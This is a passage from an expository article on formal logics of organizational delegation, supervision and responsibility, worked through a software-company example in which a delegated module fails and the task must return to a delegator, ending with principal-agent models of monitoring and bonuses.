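In a longer chain, if the director's role also stays in charge, Ines and Mara must both act after Jonas fails, and each might hire a substitute. LAO's single list does not distinguish the role that should be doing the work from the roles that answer for it. With two lists, while Jonas is working, the module would be on the programmer's list of work to do and on the leader's and director's lists of results to answer for. The company could then rule that when a delegate fails, the task returns first to the role that delegated it, so that Mara looks for a substitute before Ines has to.

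## How does responsibility return when the delegate fails?

A company that keeps the module on the leader's list until it is ready needs no special rule for failure, because Mara has to act whenever the module would otherwise never appear. But if the module leaves her list when she delegates it, the company needs a rule that puts it back if the delegate fails. Dignum and Dignum propose a "supervising duty". If a role is in charge of having an agent attempt something and the attempt fails, the role becomes responsible for the result again. In their example of the programmer who falls ill, the project leader takes the task back and either does it or gives it to someone else. The duty belongs to the role, so if Peter has replaced Mara as leader by then, he has to act.

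Dignum and Dignum's 2006 report and their 2007 paper contain no such rule. In the text they posted in 2018, it reads as follows, apart from a stray closing bracket at the end:

SD_(Z,V) φ ≡ (I_Z H_VU φ ∧ ◇(H_VU φ ∧ X¬φ)) → I_Z φ

Z is the group of supervising roles, V is the group of agents they supervise, and U contains the roles that those agents hold.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
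| I_Z H_VU φ | the supervising roles have the initiative for the agents' attempt | Mara will act to get Jonas to attempt the module |
| ◇(H_VU φ ∧ X¬φ) | on every path, now or later, the agents attempt φ, and φ is false next | Jonas will attempt the module and fail |
| → I_Z φ | if both hold, the supervising roles have the initiative for φ itself | Mara will attempt the module or attempt to put a role in charge of it |

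### Why every organization meets the duty

In LAO, X and ◇ both cover all paths. X¬φ therefore means that φ is false in every possible next state, not just in the one that comes about. But an attempt requires at least one next state in which the agents succeed, so the two conditions in the second row can never hold together:

1. Suppose that Jonas attempts the module at some state, and that the module is not ready in any next state.
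2. Since he attempts the module, he is able to finish it, so at least one step that he influences leads to a state where it is ready.
3. That state is one of the next states, which contradicts the assumption.
4. "Jonas attempts the module, and it is not ready next" is therefore false at every state, so it cannot come true eventually either.
5. The condition of the duty is false, and an implication with a false condition counts as true. The duty holds.

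The argument applies to any group and any task. The software company meets its supervising duty even if state 6, in which nobody will ever do anything about the module, stays in the tree. A company that forbade its leaders to take back delegated tasks would also meet this duty.

The 2006 report defined an attempt without requiring ability. Going back to that definition would remove the contradiction only for agents who influence no step, because they would count as attempting everything. If Jonas were too ill to influence anything, he would count as failing at every unfinished task in the company.

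The condition is still false if "next" refers to a single path. LAO has a separate symbol for this, and "Jonas attempts the module, and on this path it is not ready next" can be true. In the earlier tree, it is true at state 2 on the paths through state 4, where he falls ill. However, ◇ requires such a failure on *every* path, and there is always a path on which he never fails. Such a path takes a successful step whenever Jonas attempts the module, and any step when he does not. A successful step is always available when he attempts the module, since otherwise he would not be attempting it.

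Replacing ◇ with "on some path, eventually" gives a condition that can be true, but the duty then applies at the wrong time. At state 0, Jonas might fail later, so the leader's role must have the initiative. Mara can satisfy this requirement by handing him the module, and then she need not do anything when he falls ill. At state 4, Jonas has already failed, and LAO's time operators refer only to the present and future, so the duty no longer applies unless he might fail again. The duty could help at state 2, but only if Mara still has the initiative for Jonas's attempt after handing over the module, and LAO does not ensure that she does.

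That initiative is itself a problem. Dignum and Dignum use I_Z H_VU φ to express that Jonas works under Mara's responsibility, but the formula treats his attempt as a result that she pursues. She would have to attempt either to make him attempt the module or to put a role in charge of his attempting it. An attempt requires capability, which LAO builds from basic facts. Jonas's attempts depend instead on which steps are labelled with his name and where they lead, so no combination of basic facts logically guarantees that he attempts anything. A role cannot be in charge of his attempt either, because its list can contain only basic facts and combinations of them.

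(The printed definition for groups does count Mara as capable of producing Jonas's attempt, but only through the flaw that made a firm of accountants capable of writing software. The printed definition of group initiative also allows an empty set of agents, which would make the duty's conclusion true of every group. The derivation above does not depend on either mistake.)

### Recording who delegated

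A repaired duty has to identify the delegator and apply after the failure. LAO identifies each state with the set of facts that hold in it, so a model can retain something about the past only by including it among those facts. Let del(r, q, φ) be a basic fact that becomes true when a holder of role r puts a different role q in charge of φ. It stays true until someone achieves φ or the task returns to r. For any agent b who holds q, the duty could then read:

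del(r, q, φ) ∧ H_bq φ → X(φ ∨ I_r φ)

The formula means that if role r delegated φ to role q and a holder of q attempts φ, then in every next state either φ is true or r has the initiative for φ. X keeps its usual meaning here because the formula covers both the next states in which Jonas succeeds and those in which he fails.

Authority could not replace this record in determining who should get the module back, because both the leader and the director have authority over the programmer. If Ines skips Mara and gives the module directly to the programmer's role, the record names the director's role, and the module returns to Ines. This is reasonable, since Mara may never have heard of it.

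Schaad's formal model of organizational control connects delegation and supervision in a similar way. Delegating an obligation creates a second obligation to review the work, using evidence that the work may have produced. The review obligation exists as soon as the delegation is made, while the supervising duty in LAO requires nothing until an attempt fails.

The formula still needs one change. LAO guarantees Mara the power to delegate only while her role is in charge of the module. If her role has the initiative without being in charge, she may have to write the module herself. When they explain the duty in words, Dignum and Dignum describe the supervising roles as becoming "directly in charge", and the formula can require the same:

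del(r, q, φ) ∧ H_bq φ → X(φ ∨ incharge(O, r, φ))

By LAO's rule, the role in charge then has the initiative. In the earlier tree, the leader's role is in charge at state 4. Mara must therefore act on every path from state 4 on which the module would otherwise stay unfinished, so state 6 can no longer follow.

### From the programmer back to the director

The following run assumes that every handover succeeds and takes the module off the delegator's list. The leader also has authority over a contractor's role, which Tom holds. "Director → leader" means the director's role delegated the module to the leader's role and has not got it back.

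| State | Situation | In charge | Open records | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | the company wants the module | director | none | Ines puts the leader's role in charge |
| s2 | Mara has the module | leader | director → leader | Mara puts the programmer's role in charge |
| s3 | Jonas attempts the module | programmer | director → leader, leader → programmer | s4 or s5 |
| s4 | the module is ready | nobody | none | nothing more to do |
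| s5 | Jonas is ill and the module is not ready | leader | director → leader | Mara puts the contractor's role in charge |
| s6 | Tom attempts the module | contractor | director → leader, leader → contractor | s4 or s7 |
| s7 | Tom has failed too | leader | director → leader | Mara attempts the module herself, leading to s4 or s8 |
| s8 | Mara has failed too | director | none | Ines has to act |

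In s5 the module returns one level, to the role that delegated it. The director's record is still open but has no effect yet, because nobody has attempted the module as leader. Ines gets the module back only in s8, after Mara's own attempt has failed.

The duty as printed does not specify how far up a task should return. Z can be any group of roles, so the duty could apply to the leader, the director or both. Returning the module one level, to Mara, seems the better default. She chose Jonas and may already know who could replace him, and Ines would otherwise have to deal with every illness in the company. But Ines may then find out about the trouble only after several people have failed.

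Jonas's role does not stay in charge in s5, because otherwise he and Tom could both end up writing the module if Jonas recovered. Mara can still wait for Jonas. If he will be back tomorrow, she can put his role in charge again, which counts as another try.

Deleting a record when the task returns matters most in teams, where two roles have authority over each other. Suppose Mara delegates the module to Jonas, who delegates it back to her. If she attempts it and fails, it returns to Jonas. If he fails as well, it returns to Mara, and then to whoever first gave it to her. If the records stayed, repeated failures could send the module back and forth between the two forever. When a role has delegated the same task more than once, the model must also record the order of the delegations, so that the latest one ends first.

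A delegating role may also be vacant by the time the task returns. In LAO, a vacant role cannot be in charge, so the rule would then need an exception that sends the task up the recorded chain to the nearest role that someone holds.

### Endless retries

In both s5 and s7, the leader is in charge, the module is not ready and the same record is open. If none of the facts show that Tom failed, s5 and s7 are the same state in LAO. Mara can then appoint Tom, see him fail and appoint him again indefinitely. She satisfies the rule every time because she acts after every failure. The earlier condition against passing a task on forever does not prevent this, since Tom does attempt the module.

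The repaired duty can guarantee that the company does not stop trying before the module is ready. Suppose that the module leaves a role's list only when another role receives it, it returns to a delegator, or it is ready. Some role is then in charge for as long as the module is not ready, and by LAO's rule a role in charge must eventually act. If handovers cannot go on forever without an attempt, then on each path either the module becomes ready or people attempt it infinitely often.

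An extra assumption, that a step which is possible infinitely often must eventually occur, would exclude the second possibility. LAO has finitely many basic facts and therefore finitely many states, so an endless series of attempts must return to some state infinitely often. At least one step from that state leads to success, so under this assumption someone will eventually finish the module. The assumption doesn't limit how long this takes, so a customer who needs the module by the end of the month may still not get it in time.

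A company can instead limit the number of tries, but the model must then keep count of the failures among its facts. Let c be a fact such as "three tries have failed since role r delegated φ to role q". A second rule returns the task at that point, whether or not a holder of q made the last attempt personally:

del(r, q, φ) → X((c ∧ ¬φ) → incharge(O, r, φ))

Under this rule, Mara cannot keep appointing contractors while Ines waits. After the third failure, the module returns to the director, even if Mara has never attempted it herself. The second rule must override the first, or the last contractor's failure would also return the module to Mara.

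When each level has its own limit on attempts, the limits multiply. If Ines may give the module to Mara three times, Mara may assign it three times each time she receives it, and Jonas may make three attempts each time he receives it, then Jonas could make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts before the company gives up. A single limit for the whole task avoids this, but one unreliable programmer could then use up every attempt before Mara turns to anyone else.

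Ines has no one above her to return the module to, so she may have to change the organization. The 2006 report by Dignum and Dignum defines operations for adding or removing agents, creating or removing authority, and adding or dropping objectives. Ines could hire another programmer, put a capable colleague from another department under Mara, or drop the module.

The same report suggests reorganizing when the cost of the change plus the cost of reaching the objectives afterwards is no greater than the cost of reaching them without the change. An objective that the organization cannot reach has an infinite cost. This makes the test useless in s8 if nobody left in the company can program. The cost without the change is then infinite, so any change passes, even hiring another accountant. Ines also needs a limit on what the module is worth to the company, so that she can decide when to drop it.

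### When the delegate never tries

The returns described so far depend on a failed attempt, and in LAO an agent counts as attempting something only when it can bring it about in the next step. Suppose each step is one day and the module takes ten days to write. On the fifth day, Jonas cannot finish the module in the next step, so he does not count as attempting it. If he falls ill that evening, the module does not return to Mara. It would return only if he fell ill on the tenth day. If one step covered all ten days, falling ill on the fifth would count as a failed attempt, so whether Mara regains the duty depends on the length of step the modeler chooses.

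A deadline removes this dependence. The second rule already has room for one, because c can be a date instead of a count. If c means "day 15 has arrived", the module returns to the leader on day 15 unless it is ready, whatever Jonas has or has not done. The two rules work differently in ordinary cases:

| What happens | Return after a failed attempt | Return at a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas falls ill on the last day of work | at once | on day 15 |
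| Jonas falls ill halfway through | never | on day 15 |
| Jonas delivers a module that crashes | never | on day 15 |
| Jonas cannot program | never | on day 15 |
| Jonas never starts | never | on day 15 |

The third row follows because LAO does not count bad work as an attempt. The last two rows describe companies in which a role can be in charge of a task that no one acts on. LAO excludes such companies, but a logic in which people can neglect their duties has to allow them.

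Both Dignums had worked on deadlines before they developed LAO. *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) extends CTL, the simpler relative of CTL*, with a proposition for each agent that is true whenever that agent violates a deadline. A model can then include rules about what to do after a violation, such as returning the module to the leader. Logicians call a duty that arises from the breach of another duty "contrary-to-duty". In this case, Jonas's breach creates a duty for Mara.

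In a later paper that extends this work to ATL, Broersen argues that obligations to achieve something generally need a deadline. If Jonas has to write the delegated module "eventually", he can put it off every day without ever failing, so there is never a day when Mara should take it back.

The condition for returning the task must also be certain to come true. A calendar date will arrive, but a customer may never complain. A count of failures does not help if the delegate never starts, because the count stays at zero. A company that wants to prevent endless retries and endless delay therefore needs both a failure limit and a deadline, with the task returning when either is reached.

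Deadlines also have to leave the delegator enough time. Suppose the customer expects the module on day 30. If Mara fails, Ines needs five days to buy a substitute from another firm, so Mara's deadline can be no later than day 25. If Jonas fails, Mara needs ten days to write the module herself, so his deadline can be no later than day 15. For each delegation in the chain:

delegate's deadline + time the delegator needs after a failure ≤ delegator's deadline

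Supervision leaves the delegate less time. The customer allows thirty days, but Jonas gets at most fifteen. If Mara also wants to give a contractor ten days before she tries herself, Jonas's deadline moves to day 5, which is too early for a ten-day job.

With deadlines at each level, returning a task no longer depends on LAO's assumption that role holders always act. If Jonas does nothing by day 15, the module returns to Mara, and if she does nothing by day 25, it returns to Ines. Ines has nobody above her, so the company still has to rely on her to act.

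A deadline is slow, though, when Jonas knows on the second day that he cannot finish. He should be able to hand the module back immediately, but LAO does not guarantee him that power. Handing it back would mean putting the leader's role in charge, and the programmer's role has no authority over the leader's. The record of the delegation can provide the missing power:

if del(r, q, φ) holds and agent b holds q, then C_bq incharge(O, r, φ)

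Jonas can then return the module to the role that gave it to him, but cannot assign it to anyone else on that basis. The company could count this as a failed attempt, so that he and Mara don't hand the module back and forth indefinitely. The company would still need the deadline in case he is too ill to call in. On day 15 the module would return to Mara's list whether or not she knew he had not finished it.

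## Who must notice a failure, and who is to blame?

Mara can act on the deadline rule only if she finds out that Jonas hasn't finished. LAO can describe what the organization knows, but not what each of its members knows. Frank Dignum had earlier helped to develop a logic that can. Grossi, Dignum and colleagues (2005), in *Foundations of Organizational Structures in Multiagent Systems*, argue that designers of organizations tend to treat structure as one thing when it has at least three parts. In the table, agent a holds role r and agent b holds role s:

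| Relation from r to s | What a does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Power | delegates φ to b | b ought to achieve φ |
| Coordination | informs b that φ | b knows that φ |
| Control | monitors whether b has done something that leads to φ | if φ is false, a ought to achieve φ |

Without these relations, the same actions create no duties. Mara can ask a programmer at another firm to write the module, but her request doesn't oblige the programmer to do it. If she checks whether the module has been written, she learns the answer but has no duty to act on it.

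Power differs from LAO's structural dependency in that no role has power over itself and power need not be transitive. The company can therefore give Ines power over the leader and Mara power over the programmer without also giving Ines power over the programmer.

Control has two formal conditions. Let α be an action of b's, such as writing the module, and let *monitor* be a's check on whether b has done α. [α]φ means that φ is true after every performance of α, and K_a means "a knows that":

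if r controls s, a holds r, b holds s and [α]φ, then [*monitor*](¬φ → O_a φ)

if, in addition, K_a O_b φ, then a ought to *monitor*

Suppose the leader's role controls the programmer's. Mara knows that Jonas ought to write the module, so she ought to check whether he has. If she checks and the module isn't ready, she ought to get it ready. She can breach these duties, unlike LAO's rule for roles in charge. If she never checks, the duty to get the module ready never arises, but she has breached the duty to check.

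The first condition has a small mismatch. Mara monitors whether Jonas has written the module, but her duty depends on whether the module is ready. If Ines has quietly written it, Mara will find that Jonas hasn't, although there is nothing left to do. If nobody has written it, Mara has a duty she may not know about. It would be simpler for her to check whether the module is ready.

### Power without control

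The basic definition of a structure does not restrict how the three relations fit together. A company can therefore give the leader power over the programmer without giving anybody control over anyone. When Mara delegates the module to Jonas, he has a duty to write it, but if he falls ill, nobody has a duty to check on him or to take over.

Grossi and colleagues' definition of a sound organization excludes such companies. Whenever role r has power over role s, a chain of coordination links must lead from r to s, so that the holder of s can learn of new duties. Some role, possibly r itself, must also control s.

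This is not quite enough. Suppose the leader has power over the programmer, but the quality manager, Nora, has control. Nora has to monitor Jonas only if she knows that he has a duty. Soundness requires a link from Mara to Jonas but none from Mara to Nora, so Nora may never hear about the module. The company is still sound, but again nobody has to check on Jonas. Also requiring a chain of links from r to the controlling role would solve this. The problem doesn't arise when Mara is the controller, because in this logic delegators always know about the duties they create.

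Nora may also be the wrong person to handle the recovery. If the module is missing when she checks, she ought to get it ready, even if she can't program and has no power over anyone who can. Grossi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all agents can do what their roles require. They also recommend having several controllers, so that more people are watching. But under their definition, each controller who finds the module missing ought to get it ready, so three controllers might each hire a contractor for the same job. A company with several controllers therefore needs to separate the duty to report a failure from the duty to fix it.

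Controllers can fail too. A company can appoint someone to control Nora and someone else to control that person. Each level makes an unnoticed failure less likely, but Grossi and colleagues accept that no number of levels rules one out.

### How the delegator finds out

Mara doesn't have to do all the checking, because Jonas can report to her. But soundness requires only links from the leader down to the programmer, so a sound organization may have no reliable channel for Jonas to tell Mara that he won't finish.

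If there is such a channel, Mara can subscribe to progress reports when she delegates the module. She might ask Jonas to write only if something goes wrong, but then she can't tell whether his silence means that all is well or that he is too ill to write. If she asks for reports at fixed times, a missing report tells her that something may be wrong.

In the earlier timetable, Jonas has until day 15 and Mara until day 25. Suppose Jonas falls ill on day 5. Without reports, Mara learns this on day 15 and has just the ten days she needs to write the module herself. If she expects a report every evening, she notices on day 5 and has twenty days left, so she can give a contractor ten days and still have ten for herself.

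Reports are less useful for catching bad work, since Jonas may believe that a broken module is fine. The logic can't describe this case. Its agents can inform others only of what they know, and whatever they know is true, so every report is correct.

### Kinds of responsibility

Once Mara knows that the module is missing, the company may want to know whose fault it is. In *Organizational Structure and Responsibility*, Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum use the same three relations to distinguish several meanings of "responsible". They start from a plan that divides the organization's goal into tasks and allocates each task to a role. They say that a task suffers an "untoward event" when achieving it becomes impossible or less possible than before. Such a task is called *in jeopardy* below.

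| Kind of responsibility | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Causal | an agent whose act or omission necessarily puts a task in jeopardy that was not in jeopardy before |
| Task-based | an agent who holds the role to which the plan allocates the task |
| Social | an agent with task-based responsibility for a task that is now in jeopardy |
| Coordinational | an agent who knows that withholding some information will put another agent's task in jeopardy |
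| Failure-based | an agent whose role controls another agent's role |

Blame requires more than responsibility. An agent is blameworthy for causing a failure if it is causally responsible and knows that its act or omission will jeopardize the task. Under a second definition, an agent that neglects its own task is blameworthy if it has task-based responsibility, knows that it does, and can achieve the task.

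As printed, the second definition doesn't mention failure. It makes Mara blameworthy for the module as soon as she has the task, knows she has it and is able to deliver, even if she delivers on time. The definition should also require that the task is in jeopardy. She must then have had the knowledge and ability before the failure, since she can't achieve a task once it has become impossible.

The causal definition also needs repair. Suppose a flood is about to destroy the company's servers, and nobody can stop it. Whatever Jonas does, the module will necessarily be in jeopardy afterwards, so the definition makes him causally responsible for the loss even if he only makes coffee. It should also require that the task might have escaped jeopardy if he had not done what he did.

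### The reviewer who never got the message

Royakkers and colleagues illustrate the role of knowledge with the editorial board of a journal. The chair should ask a board member to review some papers within a week but forgets to do so. The member doesn't review them, and the board is now less likely to notify the authors on time. If the whole week counts as one step, the definitions give these results:

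| | Chair | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Causally responsible | yes, since the reviewer could not act without the message | yes, since the reviewer did not review |
| Task-based responsibility for the reviews | no | yes |
| Socially responsible for them | no | yes |
| Coordinational responsibility | yes, if the chair knew what silence would cause | no |
| Blameworthy | yes, if the chair knew what silence would cause | no, since the reviewer did not know about the task |

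The reviewer's result is sensible. The organization can turn to the reviewer for an explanation, and "nobody told me" is a good one.

It is harder to say whether the chair is to blame, because the chair *forgot*. If forgetting means no longer knowing, the chair isn't blameworthy either, and under the formulas nobody is. Royakkers and colleagues write that people who "could have known" are also to blame, but their formulas include only actual knowledge. Another of their principles partly fills the gap by assigning coordinational responsibility to anyone who has a coordination link to the reviewer and can check the information that the reviewer needs. Since this kind of responsibility includes knowledge by definition, the principle implies that the chair knew what silence would cause, simply because of the chair's position. It would be more natural to blame the chair for not looking at the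 list of papers, but that requires a formula for what someone could easily have found out.

The length of a step also matters, as it did for failed attempts in LAO. Suppose the chair's silence on Monday already makes timely reviews less likely. By Friday, when the reviewer has done nothing, the task has been in jeopardy for days, so the reviewer's omission can't put it in jeopardy. Only the chair is then causally responsible.

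Jeopardy does help when Jonas falls ill halfway through the work, which LAO doesn't count as a failed attempt. In the version of control that Royakkers and colleagues use, the controller's duty arises as soon as monitoring takes place and the task is in jeopardy. Mara can therefore acquire the duty on the day Jonas falls ill. The company would have to decide how much jeopardy is enough, because even a short delay makes the module slightly less likely to be finished. And if producing the module has already become impossible, Mara can't fulfil the duty to produce it.

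### Why the delegator keeps the task

Suppose the plan allocates the module to the leader's role, and Mara delegates it to Jonas. He now has a duty to write it. But task-based responsibility depends on the plan, which still names the leader's role, so Mara keeps that responsibility and Jonas doesn't acquire it. If he does nothing, he may be causally responsible for the failure, while she is socially responsible for it. Jonas can concede that he didn't do the work but point out that the company appointed her to do it.

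This argument follows from the definition, and someone who thinks delegation transfers responsibility could reply that delegating changes the plan. The substantive question is who may change it. In Royakkers and colleagues' view, Mara can't release herself by finding someone else to do the work, but Ines, or whoever approves the company's plans, can release her by allocating the module to the programmer's role. Contract law likewise leaves the release to the creditor.

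On this view, someone in the middle of a chain of delegation may not be responsible for a failure, even if she failed in her duty. Suppose the plan allocates the module to the director's role. Ines, the director, delegates it to Mara, the leader, who delegates it to Jonas, the only programmer who can write it. He does nothing. Ines is socially responsible and Jonas is causally responsible. Mara has failed in her duty to Ines, but the plan didn't allocate the module to her role, and nothing she did made the failure necessary. She can have only failure-based responsibility, and only if the leader's role controls the programmer's. A company that wants its middle managers to answer for their staff therefore has to give them control as well as power.

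### Taking a risk with someone else's task

*Towards a Formalization of Responsibility* (de Lima, Royakkers and Dignum, 2008) shows that having a task and having failed at it are connected. In its example, the director of a finance department makes an employee, Alice, responsible for keeping the balance of every account positive. On Tuesday one account holds 10,000 euros and another holds 50. The company will spend 5,000 euros from the second account on either Tuesday or Wednesday. Alice decides to wait until Wednesday to move any money, but the company spends it on Tuesday, and the director tells her that she is responsible for the negative balance.

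The director uses "responsible" in two senses. Alice's *forward-looking* responsibility is a duty to keep the balance positive, together with the ability to guarantee it. *Backward-looking* responsibility concerns a duty she has violated. De Lima and colleagues prove that if a group has forward-looking responsibility for a result and follows a strategy that is certain to prevent it, the group is backward-looking responsible for the violation.

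However, Alice's strategy was not certain to fail, because she could have made the transfer in time if the company had spent the money on Wednesday. In a faithful model of the story, neither the theorem nor the definition of backward-looking responsibility applies to her, since both require that her strategy guarantee a violation. She took a risk and lost, and delegators often take similar risks, for instance when Mara gives the module to a programmer who usually delivers.

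(The definitions also assume that Alice knows what the company's spending will do to the balance. De Lima and colleagues acknowledge that we probably wouldn't blame her otherwise, and leave knowledge for later work.)

Alice seems responsible because she could have prevented the negative balance by moving money on Tuesday. This judgment rests on what philosophers call the principle of alternative possibilities, that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Naumov and Tao (2023) call every version of responsibility based on this principle "counterfactual responsibility". In a simple version, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it happened and the agent had a course of action that would have prevented it, whatever everyone else did. LAO can't express this test because it can't express guarantees.

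### One module and two decisions

Suppose Jonas can program and Mara can't. On Monday, Mara either passes a module to Jonas or shelves it. If she passes it on, Jonas either writes it on Tuesday, which always succeeds, or does nothing.

Mara shelves the module, so Jonas never gets a turn and cannot prevent the failure. Mara could have passed the module on, but Jonas might then have done nothing. Neither of them had a course of action that was certain to prevent the failure, so nobody is responsible, which logicians call a responsibility gap.

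Now suppose that Mara can program too and could have written the module herself on Monday. Instead, she passes the task to Jonas, who does nothing. Mara could have prevented the failure on Monday and Jonas on Tuesday, so both are responsible, and the responsibility is diffused between them.

On these results, a leader who can do the work herself is responsible whenever a delegate fails to do it, however sensible it was to delegate, but a leader who can't do the work is not responsible even if she shelves it. This difference is uncomfortable because, if the company punished people on this basis, its leaders would have a reason not to learn to program.

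Another test asks who made the failure unavoidable:

| What happens | Who could have prevented the failure? | Who made it unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara can't program and shelves the module | nobody | Mara |
| Mara can't program and passes it on, and Jonas does nothing | Jonas | Jonas |
| Mara can program but passes it on, and Jonas does nothing | Mara and Jonas | Jonas |

If people take turns, everyone can see the earlier moves, and chance plays no part, then exactly one person is responsible under the second test for any failure that was not certain from the start. That person made the move that removed the last chance of success. This closes the gap, but it places all the responsibility on the last person who could have helped, so if ten capable programmers decline the module one after another, only the tenth is responsible.

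A person can also be responsible for a gap. When Mara shelves the module, nobody could have prevented the failure, but she could have prevented the gap. If she had passed the module on, Jonas would either have written it or been responsible for not writing it. By the first test, Mara is therefore responsible for the combined fact that the module is missing and nobody is responsible for its absence. This seems a fair description of a manager who makes sure that a decision never reaches anyone who could act on it.

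### When nobody could see the other's choice

The second test can also fail if people act without seeing each other's choices. Suppose Mara and Jonas each build half of the module on the same day. Each must choose one of two data formats, and the halves work together only if the formats match. Mara chooses the first format, Jonas chooses the second, and the module doesn't work. Neither could have guaranteed a match, and neither choice made a mismatch unavoidable, so nobody is responsible under either test.

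If Mara had chosen first and told Jonas, he could have matched her format, and he would have been responsible for a mismatch. A coordination link can therefore close a gap without giving anyone new skills or authority.

The first test ignores what a person knows, which causes problems even when only one person acts. Suppose Jonas has lost the password to the finished module and has one try before the system deletes the module. One of the thousands of passwords he could type would save it, so he has a course of action that prevents the loss. But he doesn't know which password is right, and it would be unfair to blame him for a wrong guess. The test should require that he had a course of action that he *knew* would work.

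The principle of alternative possibilities can also excuse too much. Naumov and Tao note that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and many others see exceptions to it. Suppose Jonas decides to go fishing instead of writing the module, unaware that the server has crashed and he couldn't have written it anyway. He is not responsible under the principle, because he could not have prevented the failure. Many people would still think badly of his decision, though they might not hold him responsible for the missing module.

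### Many hands

In the example of the mismatched formats, Mara and Jonas could have prevented the failure together by agreeing on a format. They pass the test as a pair, though neither passes it alone. This is an example of the problem of many hands, in which an organization is responsible for a bad outcome but none of its members can be held responsible for it.

The definitions of de Lima and colleagues allow the same thing with duties. In their logic, every group has its own violation marker, and no rule connects it to the members' markers. Suppose Mara and Jonas, as a pair, have a duty to deliver a module that either of them could write, and both do nothing. The pair has violated its duty, but neither Mara nor Jonas has violated an individual duty.

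Giving Mara and Jonas each a personal duty to make sure that the module is delivered doesn't solve the problem under these definitions. Neither person's idleness alone guarantees failure, because the other might have written the module, so neither is backward-looking responsible, although the pair is. Testing whether each could have prevented the failure works better here, because both count as responsible under that test. But it doesn't help with the formats, where neither could have prevented the failure alone.

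### Deciding in advance who answers

An organization can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance who will answer for a failure. *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, V. Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016) presents a logic for doing this. It distinguishes three groups for every norm: the addressees, to whom it applies; the actors, who should carry it out; and the responsibles, who must make sure that this happens and may face sanctions if it doesn't. When the law requires children under sixteen to attend school, the children are the addressees and the actors, but their parents are responsible. When a removal company has to move a piano and hires a specialist to do it, the company is the addressee and is responsible, but the specialist is the actor.

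Actors and responsibles can each be individual members, appointed representatives or a whole group, which gives nine combinations:

| | Each member answers | A representative answers | The whole group answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each member acts** | committee members return their reviews | employees do a task, and management takes the blame | every child cleans a table, or the class loses its break |
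| **A representative acts** | the group leader submits a report, or every student fails | the secretary takes minutes, and the chair answers for them | the child who broke a flowerpot confesses, or the class loses its break |
| **The group acts together** | children may not enter a shop in groups of more than three | doctoral students pack their supervisor's things, and the supervisor takes the blame | the children clean the classroom together, or the class loses its break |

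For the module, the company could be the addressee, Jonas the actor and Mara the responsible person, with day 15 as the deadline. If Jonas sees to it that the module is ready before then, no violation occurs. Otherwise a violation occurs on day 15, and the formula for it includes all three parties.

The formula requires the actors themselves to produce the result. Suppose Jonas falls ill and Mara writes the module in time. The customer is satisfied, but there is still a violation because Jonas didn't see to it, and Mara has to answer for that violation. For most tasks it would be better to check only whether the result is achieved. A company that cares who writes the module, perhaps because the work requires a license, could keep the formula as it is.

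Aldewereld and colleagues also require, sensibly, that the actors be under the power of those responsible. It would be unfair, and probably useless, to punish Mara for what a programmer does in a department that doesn't answer to her. Some of their examples fit this requirement badly. If every student fails because the group leader misses a deadline, the requirement puts the leader under the students' power, though one might expect the reverse.

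For groups, the requirement is also too weak, because it is satisfied if each actor is under the power of at least one responsible person. Aldewereld and colleagues give the example of a scientific experiment run on cloud services, for which a computing officer and a domain expert are jointly responsible. The expert has power, directly or through the officer, over everyone whose services the experiment needs, but the officer has power over only some of them. They point out that if the two had agreed to put the officer in charge, the officer could not have directed everyone needed to fulfill the norm. Both would still have to answer for the violation. The organization could instead split the norm, so that the officer answers only for the services the officer can direct.

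Naming a responsible person solves the problem of many hands in one sense, since the customer always knows whom to ask. But a violation doesn't depend on what that person knew. If Jonas hides his illness and sends cheerful reports until day 15, Mara still answers for the missing module. The company could excuse her by adding a knowledge condition like the one for blameworthiness. Leaders would then have a reason not to ask for reports, unless the condition also covered what they could have found out.

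## How do economists and organization researchers model supervision?

Most of the logics do not represent people's reasons for neglecting a duty or hiding a failure. In a footnote to the 2007 version of LAO, Dignum and Dignum explain that they see agents purely as actors that have no goals of their own and use their capabilities to work toward the organization's objectives. Economists instead start by assuming that people might prefer to do something other than their assigned work.

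Economists and organization researchers call the party that delegates the *principal* and the party that does the work the *agent*, a narrower use of "agent" than the logicians'. Goldstein's *Moral Hazard* describes the standard case. The owners of a firm delegate running it to managers, who have their own aims and may not work hard because they find effort burdensome. The owners could solve this problem by paying for effort if they could see it. Since they can't, they can pay only for performance, which also depends on luck.

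### The price of hard work

Suppose Jonas produces a working module with probability 0.9 if he works hard and 0.5 if he coasts. Hard work costs him 20, meaning that he would want at least 20 in return for it. The company sees only whether the module works, and pays him a bonus b if it does. He works hard if

0.9b − 20 ≥ 0.5b, which means b ≥ 50

With a bonus of 50, the company expects to pay 45 for effort that costs Jonas 20. The other 25 is what he could expect to earn by coasting, and he keeps it unless the company can cut his base salary. This extra payment can prevent worthwhile work. If the module is worth 80, hard work adds 0.4 × 80 = 32 to its expected value, which is more than the 20 it costs. But the company would have to pay 45 to gain 32, so it does better to offer no bonus and let him coast.

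Now suppose Mara checks on Jonas. If he is coasting, she notices with probability q, and he loses the bonus even if the module works. If he is working hard, she never accuses him. His condition becomes

0.9b − 20 ≥ 0.5(1 − q)b, which means b ≥ 20 / (0.4 + 0.5q)

| Chance that Mara notices coasting | Smallest bonus | Expected payment | Most the company would pay for her checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | – |
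| 0.2 | 40 | 36 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 30.8 | 27.7 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 20 | 25 |

The last column applies if the company would pay the bonus of 50 without checks. For the module worth 80, it would pay no bonus without checks, and checks that succeed half the time are worth at most 4.3. False accusations make checks less useful. If Mara notices coasting half the time but also accuses Jonas of coasting one time in ten when he works hard, the bonus has to rise from 30.8 to 35.7.

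In this kind of model, supervision affects behavior before anything goes wrong. Mara's checks are useful because Jonas expects them, and if they make him work hard, she never catches him shirking. In LAO, by contrast, the supervising duty matters only after an attempt has failed.

### Deals between supervisor and worker

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the supervisor is a production engineer who samples a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. If the engineer's pay is flat, he gains nothing by lying, so the company gets the information for the lowest salary at which an engineer will take the job.

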